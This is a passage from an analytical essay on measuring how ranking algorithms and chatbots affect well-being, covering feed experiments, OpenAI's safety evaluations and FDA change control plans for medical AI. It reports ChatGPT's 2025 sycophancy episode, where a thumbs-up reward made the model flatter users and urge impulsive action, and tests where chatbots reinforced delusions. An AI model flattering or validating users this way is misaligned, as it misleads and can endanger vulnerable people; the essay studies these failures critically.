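| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

People slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking to those they would have seen in chronological order, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. The result for political tweets counts against the usual defence of engagement ranking, that it gives people what they want.

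Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets out of about 20 that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with. Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets made the feed much less hostile without this loss of opposing views. Nobody used either simulated feed, and a selection from only 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

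A later study points to replies as a likely cause. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American users' stated values with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.30 with posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans. Users' likes and reposts mostly matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Facebook had given a comment 30 times the weight of a like. The researchers haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, but the explanation fits both companies.

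### Experiments on real feeds

An audit shows what a ranking selects and how people react at the time. To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to assign feeds at random and measure the effects later. Four recent experiments did this in the United States, three of them with browser extensions that changed what participants saw.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts expressing contempt for political opponents or for democratic rules far down some participants' feeds, and added more of these posts to other participants' feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which ran during and after the 2024 presidential election and tested five rankings, three of them from a competition among researchers.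 Some rankings moved up compassionate or well-reasoned posts, while others inserted news from credible sources or political posts likely to interest both parties.

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), the extension hid toxic posts and comments altogether. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) needed no extension for the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid people to use the feed they were assigned.

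| Experiment | Participants | Political effect | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 10 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, no lasting effect |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, six months | Polarisation down 0.027 SD | None found |
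| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks | Switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and news 0.12 SD to the right; no effect on polarisation | None found |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, six weeks | Not a main outcome | Symptoms of anxiety and depression up 0.15 SD |

The degrees are points on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one fell by 1.5 points. That is tiny for any individual, but the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the fall would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The result is barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. It is still fairly credible because the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction and Piccardi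 and colleagues had found a similar effect.

The change did the platforms little harm. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit than the control group, but 0.32 more on X. They also rated their experience on the platforms slightly worse (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of the ranking that added news and one that replaced political posts with posts that challenge stereotypes.

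More surprisingly, hiding toxic posts raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random in another group had no such effect, so gaps in the feed can't explain the result. Hiding toxic posts also made participants lonelier (by 0.34 SD), and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that even hostile posts help people keep up with what those around them are talking about.

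With 664 participants, the true effect on symptoms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and one experiment is too little evidence for a moderation policy. But the experiment does make it hard to defend using a single measure of "healthier" social media. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and less sad when they saw fewer hostile posts. A team that chose a ranking by asking people how they felt while scrolling might therefore keep a version that made them lonelier over six weeks.

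In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed people's political views, but switching it off did not change them back. People had started to follow accounts the algorithm showed them, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. A company that turns off its ranking for some existing users and treats them as the comparison group could therefore wrongly conclude that the ranking never had an effect.

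Small effects are also worth measuring, and large platforms have enough users to detect them. Allcott and colleagues (2025) report that people who left Facebook entirely for the six weeks before the 2020 US election improved by 0.060 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. A simple experiment needs only about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. A change in ranking would probably have a smaller effect, which would take more people to detect, but Facebook had nearly three billion users in 2021. The researchers who built browser extensions, by contrast, had to recruit people one by one and couldn't alter feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media.

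### IEEE 7010 and the missing measurements

A standard for this kind of measurement already exists. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff and Ayesh, 2020) introduces a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. Unlike IEEE 7000, which turns values into requirements, IEEE 7010 focuses more on what happens to people over the system's whole life.

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes the assessment as a repeated cycle in which the results of each round inform the next. The team analyses the system's likely effects internally, consults users and people affected indirectly, and collects data on their well-being. The assessment covers twelve domains, including emotions, psychological well-being, health, community, work, government and the environment.

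For the 2018 change, this would have meant choosing indicators before the launch, such as loneliness, trust in other people and hostility between parties, then measuring them among users and the wider public. Covering several domains would have been useful, because Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that a change can improve one and harm another. But IEEE recommended practices advise teams without setting requirements, so a company could follow this one, find that loneliness had risen and still keep its ranking. The company would need to add its own acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rise in loneliness after six months.

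*Principles to Practices* argues for the assessment with a hypothetical developer who discovers that a product might increase air pollution. The example shows what the method could find, but not that using it changes a product. Better evidence would be a dated record of a company measuring a harm, changing its system and measuring again. A randomised trial would be better still, with some product teams using IEEE 7010, others working as usual, and outsiders comparing what they launched.

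### Who should choose the target

Many people object to a company choosing what counts as societal well-being. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for showing fewer conservative videos. A platform can change how voters feel about each other without their noticing, whereas a government would have to do so in public. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, although it changed how warmly some of them felt towards the other party.

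The usual reply is that every ranking already embodies a choice. Samidh Chakrabarti, a former leader of Facebook's civic engagement team, made the related point that this kind of work requires a view of what good and bad content are (quoted in Warzel, *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*). Ranking by engagement doesn't avoid the choice. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, demoted traditional news media and shifted people's opinions, whether or not anyone at X intended that. A chronological feed doesn't avoid the choice either, because it favours whoever posts most often.

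The reply is right that no feed is neutral, so a company is responsible for its ranking even if it leaves it unchanged. That doesn't give the company the right to decide for everyone. Amsterdam also had to choose a measure of fairness, and its Participation Council still had good reason to object to how the city used its power.

Letting each user choose a ranking would answer part of the objection, because people could decide whether they prefer a calmer feed or more news. But individual users can't choose how political parties behave, and a party that gains attention by attacking its opponents affects even people who have never used the app. The simulated feed of Milli and colleagues also suggests that some users would choose to see less from the other political side.

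For those wider effects, the company would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if it published its target and guardrails and let outside researchers run experiments on the live feed. Elected bodies or representative panels of users could then debate specific trade-offs, such as how much extra loneliness to accept in return for less partisan hostility. Facebook's 2018 announcement promised more meaningful interactions but did not mention the points assigned to a comment or an angry-face reaction, so outsiders could not object to those weights before they took effect.

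## ChatGPT and the well-being of its users

Facebook used likes and comments to infer whether its users were having meaningful exchanges. The well-being of ChatGPT's users isn't much easier to measure, even though many of them ask the chatbot about their relationships, health and fears, and often say how they feel.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are an ambiguous proxy, because daily users include both people who solve a new problem each morning and people who can't get through the day without ChatGPT. The company also holds itself to "one test": whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support.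 Two employees could easily disagree about the answer. Two episodes in 2025 pushed OpenAI to be more specific.

### A reward for replies that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

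OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. OpenAI first shows the model examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

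Adding a new signal can change which reply scores highest even if the other signals stay the same. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores frank criticism higher than praise, but users give praise more thumbs-up ratings.

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
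| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The praising response scores higher once the thumbs signal carries more than a third of the weight. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar happened in April. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account is plausible, but OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

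### Good A/B results and uneasy testers

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But the company judges such A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In another instance of Goodhart's law, it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good rating in the A/B test mostly confirmed that the training had worked.

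Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They weren't looking for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. This rule had no acceptance criterion, so OpenAI had no agreed way to decide what to do when the testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

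By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* quotes chief executive Sam Altman admitting that "we missed the mark".

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, as safety risks already could. The company committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and describe known limitations more clearly.

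These rules address what went wrong in April, because a tester's unease now counts as a reason to stop, but they don't specify how much unease is enough. Sycophancy got its own test only after it had caused trouble, so the next unwanted trait could also reach users unless testers recognise it and managers listen to them.

### The documents behind the tests

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024. It contains rules and default behaviours, and ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users, so that a model can decide which to follow when they conflict. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, calls its equivalent a constitution. The January 2026 version explains its reasons more fully, in the hope that Claude will apply them in situations nobody foresaw.

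Both documents discourage flattery and unhealthy dependence, but neither makes them easy to test for. Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This definition is sensible, since someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming. But a grader who reads only the conversation can't observe what the user would think on reflection.

A rule that is easy to check can still conflict with what a user needs. In 2025, OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should help users think through a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it directly. A grader can easily see whether a reply contains a verdict. But if the user has described being hit, plain advice to get somewhere safe would be better than a list of pros and cons.

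*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested how closely 16 models from six developers follow these documents. It turned more than 100 statements from the companies' published guidelines into test prompts and used language models to judge the replies. Compliance differed between developers by up to 20 per cent. The judges included the developers' own models, so a model could fail its developer's guidelines when judged by a model from the same developer.

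In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the documents themselves. They generated scenarios in which two legitimate values conflict, put them to 12 leading models, and found more than 70,000 cases in which the responses diverged significantly. Such disagreement often pointed to a contradiction or an ambiguity in the text. For example, a model may have to assume that a user means well and also refuse a request that could cause harm, without a rule for which takes priority. Because the scenarios were built to provoke conflict, the count doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

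### Turning "respond well" into defined behaviours

In October 2025, OpenAI tried to make part of its Model Spec testable. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. The work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI also made it more explicit in the Model Spec that the model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely to signs of delusion or mania, and notice indirect signs of a risk of suicide or self-harm.

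OpenAI first mapped the possible harms and looked for ways to measure them. It then had outside experts review its definitions, trained the model, and measured again. It put the definitions in detailed guides called taxonomies, which describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired replies. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being.

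More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated the models' replies, or advised on the approach. This is much closer to requirements engineering than April's thumbs ratings were, because people with relevant expertise helped decide what a good reply is.

One of OpenAI's published examples shows how hard the distinctions are to draw. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT answers that it wants to add to the good things people give the user, not replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others. It also offers to be there "anytime" and ends by asking what makes these conversations easier. A clinician could read that question as a useful way to explore the user's loneliness, while a critic could point out that it invites the user to keep talking to the chatbot.

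The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. If about half the replies had been undesirable, guessing would have produced agreement half the time, so the clinicians' rate was roughly midway between chance and full agreement. A model can therefore follow OpenAI's taxonomy almost perfectly and still give replies that a quarter of clinicians would dispute.

### What the October scores measure

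A system card is a company's report on a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October model with the version released on 15 August. Each score is the share of replies that a language model judged to be free of content OpenAI's policies disallow. The table adds the drop in failing replies, calculated from these scores, alongside two other measurements.

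| | Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| August model's score | 0.273 | 0.507 |
| October model's score | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| Drop in failing replies on the test | 90% | 95% |
| Estimated drop in real use, compared with August | 65% | 80% |
| Drop found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 42% |

OpenAI marks both August scores with asterisks because these tests didn't exist when it released the August model. The company ran them on the model afterwards, so it didn't know the 0.273 score at release.

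OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests sensitive to improvement, but it also exaggerates the difference between old and new models. A new model that was no better overall but failed in different conversations would still score higher than the old one on these tests. OpenAI also used the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so the score partly measures how well the model learned the definitions in its training. The company warns that error rates on these tests are not typical of everyday use.

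The separate estimate of 65 to 80 per cent fewer undesired replies comes from real conversations. For self-harm and suicide, the estimated drop was 65 per cent. These estimates should reflect users' experience better than the test scores do, but OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, which are rare. By its estimate, 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about one flag in 12 would be right. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially.

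The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5 reduced undesired replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25 per cent compared with GPT-4o. If that reduction and the later one of 65 per cent had applied to the same conversations, the combined drop would have been about 74 per cent, nearly twice what the clinicians found for mental health. The conversations and methods differed, so the figures don't contradict each other. But the improvement looks smaller when people do the rating, and their figures deserve more weight than the jump from 0.273 to 0.926.

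OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent talked explicitly about possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, they now amount to about 700,000 people in the first group and 1.5 million in each of the other two, with some overlap.

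### Risk that builds up across conversations

Some requests look harmless without the context of earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a change for cases in which signs of suicide, self-harm or violence emerge gradually. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about relevant earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes if a later request raises a serious concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

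On difficult internal tests with separate conversations, safe replies increased by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. Within single long conversations, they increased by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels, so these figures are hard to interpret. An increase of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 safe replies in 100, or from 60 to 90.

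In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an incorrect summary could make ChatGPT treat a novelist's research as a threat. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them. However, errors affecting a few people would barely change an average over everyday chats. The summaries also create a conflict like the one in the body sensor network, since a person may want help in a crisis but not want a company to keep a record of it.

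### A worse test result and a launch in August 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI had moved to a harder test, in which an adversarial simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its replies. The grader checks every reply, not just the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results for two new models, Sol and Luna, and for the version of GPT-5.5 Instant they replaced.

| Share of replies that comply with policy | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
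|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

These scores are not comparable with those from October 2025, because the tests and graders have changed. Within the table, the share of failing replies on self-harm rose from 3.3 per cent under the old model to 9.9 per cent under Sol, an increase that OpenAI calls statistically significant. If failures occurred independently, 71 per cent of conversations with ten replies would have had no failures under the old model, compared with 35 per cent under Sol. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so both shares would be higher.

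OpenAI released Sol anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The decision is hard to reconcile with the company's commitment, made after April 2025, to block launches based on proxy measurements even when online results look good.

OpenAI has a better defence than it had in April. It checked its online experiments for undesirable replies, not just for replies people liked. The offline tests were deliberately difficult, and Sol still did better on self-harm than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.852. But rare failures are easy to miss in online experiments. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so an experiment with 200,000 messages would include about 100 of them. If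 undesirable replies to those messages rose from 1 to 3 per cent, the count would go from one to three, too small a change to distinguish from chance. OpenAI doesn't report how large its experiments were. Its decision would have been easier to judge if it had set a maximum acceptable decline before testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports significant gains over earlier models in recognising implicit signs of self-harm and violence. Later that month, OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench, an open set of tests that was developed with more than 80 licensed experts and covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. This is a useful addition because a reply can avoid all disallowed content and still not help the user. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes the new benchmark alongside the simulated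 conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

### Outside tests and objections

One objection is that OpenAI writes the rules, trains the model, builds the test and supplies the grader. An outside evaluation in August 2026 partly addresses this. Transluce, an organisation that studies and tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight developers. It defined 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts, then used automated judges to look for them in the conversations.

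Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and directed people to human support more often. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, against 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. This supports OpenAI's claim of a real improvement, although Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, not in the chatbots most people had used. The remaining failures often occurred when a model treated the situation as a practical task. For example, some recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the writing was about the user's own suicide.

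The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* was much more critical. It rated the product, which OpenAI had announced in August 2026, an "Unacceptable Risk" that October. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that required it. It also fell below the institute's 95 per cent threshold for three of the five most severe harms. Parents received no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. They received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

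In OpenAI's own tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 for self-harm. The two results may differ partly because OpenAI checked whether replies broke its rules, whereas the institute also checked whether ChatGPT had offered the help that was needed. A sympathetic reply that mentions no helpline could pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's.

The institute also complains that ChatGPT still talks like a friend when teenagers treat it like a person. The Model Spec's section for teenagers forbids the model to claim consciousness or suggest that it has feelings for the user. A grader can check for those claims, but a reply without them can still sound like a close friend, so the institute and OpenAI could disagree about whether ChatGPT had followed the Model Spec.

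OpenAI usually points out that its published error rates come from deliberately hard cases and that the live product has extra safeguards. This argument is weaker against the institute's results, because the institute tested the live product on teen accounts. But the institute also chose its prompts, so its results don't show how often real teenagers fail to get a referral.

According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful death lawsuit involving an American teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Even if it did, that doesn't settle the matter. A chatbot can recommend help in one message and do harm in another, which is a good reason to test whole conversations.

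### Loneliness and dependence among users

All these tests examine replies. To find out what happens to the people who receive them, researchers have to follow users.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) described a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text or to one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. No group went without ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

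Chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. It also describes short experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. As with social media feeds, how people feel during use may be a poor predictor of how they fare over a longer period.

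Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, come closer to isolating the effect of use. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked their access to more than 30 assistants.

| Effect of two weeks without AI | Difference from the one-day group |
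|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 SD |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Emotional state and broader well-being | No significant difference |
| Time spent working | No significant difference |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD |

The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. The first estimate is compatible with a true effect between almost zero and about 0.19 SD, and only 442 participants completed the later survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, so they may differ from people who would refuse.

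The likely cause is that ChatGPT replaces some everyday contact with other people. About 84 per cent of participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants reported that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have put to AI. If this explains the result, ChatGPT can make people slightly lonelier even by answering ordinary questions well. A test of emotional reliance would not detect this, because nothing is wrong with any of the replies.

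OpenAI's efforts to make replies safer are still worthwhile, because a person with delusions needs a chatbot that doesn't confirm them, whether or not the average user becomes less lonely. But neither trial compared models with different safety scores, so they can't show whether a higher score leads to better well-being. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement doesn't report whether users were doing better after the update. A 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), found that the effect of sycophancy on users remains unclear.

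OpenAI could test the link directly by giving a new model to a random group of users a few weeks before everyone else, then asking both groups about loneliness, dependence and contact with other people. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would take about 1,600 respondents in each group. Only 0.15 per cent of users show signs of emotional attachment. If OpenAI wanted all the respondents to come from these users, and one in 20 of them agreed to answer, each group would need to contain about 21 million users, or roughly 2 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly total.

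## Medical AI with fixed requirements and planned updates

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with a worse self-harm score than the model it replaced, and it had not published how large a decline it would accept. In the United States, makers of medical AI can agree on such a limit with their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before they change anything. Medicine has also long used randomised trials, and doctors already record many of the outcomes that matter, such as a cancer diagnosis. The field therefore offers some of the best examples of combining a specification with evidence from use.

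### How a change control plan works

FDA normally authorises one version of a device, and the maker has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a hip implant better than a machine-learning model, which its developers may want to retrain every few months. FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The maker describes future changes in the plan and, once FDA has authorised it, can make those changes without a new application.

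FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the 2024 edition, FDA explains that the protocol should cover data, retraining, evaluation and the release of updates, and should include acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. A maker whose update fails those criteria can't release it under the plan. If the maker releases a significant change anyway, FDA can ask a court to stop sales or seize the device.

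A plan can even cover a model that updates itself automatically. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies*, a recent review, notes that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a company defines at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

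### A lung scan program that passed a poor test

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Doctors struggle to tell the disease from about 200 related ones, and when they remain unsure, a surgeon may have to remove a piece of lung for examination.

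FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the evidence behind the original authorisation in 2024. The test included 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. It measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. Imvaria's criteria were specificity above 80 per cent and sensitivity no worse than that of five experts, who saw the scans and medical charts but no biopsy results.

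| | Fibresolve | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41% | 13% |
| Specificity | 87% | 96% |

Fibresolve met both criteria, but FDA disagreed with them. The experts followed strict rules and diagnosed the disease only when the signs were definite, so they missed most cases but raised few false alarms. Imvaria compared Fibresolve's sensitivity with that of this cautious panel, and its specificity with a much lower threshold. A program that flagged 15 per cent of patients at random would, on average, have had a sensitivity of 15 per cent and a specificity of 85 per cent, exceeding both thresholds. Fibresolve did far better than that, but a requirement can have a precise acceptance criterion and still be a poor test.

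FDA found "a small probable benefit", provided that a team of specialists reviews each result. That review is a domain assumption, which can be written on a label, but the software can't guarantee that it happens. Because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, FDA also required a post-approval study with modern scans.

### The first update under the plan

FDA (2025) cleared a change control plan for Fibresolve that November.

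| Part of the plan | Content for Fibresolve |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | A new model architecture, new training data, or extra inputs alongside the scan, such as age, sex and lung function |
| Protocol | Compare the new version with the previous one by the statistical standards of the original authorisation. Performance must be at least non-inferior. |
| Impact assessment | **Benefit:** better performance, or performance that holds for more kinds of patient. **Risk:** worse performance. **Safeguard:** evaluate the model on test data and test the code. |

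"Non-inferior" means not worse by more than a stated margin. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports version 2's results. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author, and the paper dates the plan to the original authorisation, which FDA's record contradicts. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. On the same 300 patients, version 2 found 37 of the 83 with the disease, three more than version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the 217 without it, three fewer than version 1.

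Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the protocol didn't require an improvement. Imvaria only had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points in either measure. The 95 per cent confidence intervals included falls of at most 1.2 points in sensitivity and 0.5 points in specificity, so version 2 passed. Version 2 was no better than version 1 at finding early disease, and both found only about one case in eight among patients whose lungs still worked well.

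Ten points is a generous margin for a test with a sensitivity of 41 per cent, since a version that lost that much would miss about eight of the 34 patients that version 1 found. Small declines could also add up if the maker compares each version only with the last, because each decline could pass on its own. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also checked version 2 against fixed minimums of 30 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity, which would stop a gradual decline if later versions also have to meet them.

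The choice of patients worries me more. Using the same 300 patients makes comparisons between versions precise, but their scans are the old ones that led FDA to ask for a new study. If Imvaria tests update after update on them, it will also tend to keep changes that happen to suit those 300 people, even if it never trains a model on their scans. Recent scans from new patients would solve both problems, though confirmed diagnoses of an uncommon disease are slow to collect.

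### How many plans exist and what they disclose

Few devices have such a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek's team calls this a possible missed opportunity and suspects there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. In public documents, 90 per cent of the plans listed the intended changes, 83 per cent described a protocol, 74 per cent explained how users would hear about updates, and 72 per cent included an impact assessment.

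A more detailed review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, scored the public summaries of 34 radiology devices with plans. Scores averaged 5 out of 8 and ranged from 0 to 8. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or a fall in performance that would trigger retraining. For nine devices, the FDA's database didn't match the device's summary. Use of the plans is growing, however, as 22 of the 34 devices were cleared in 2025.

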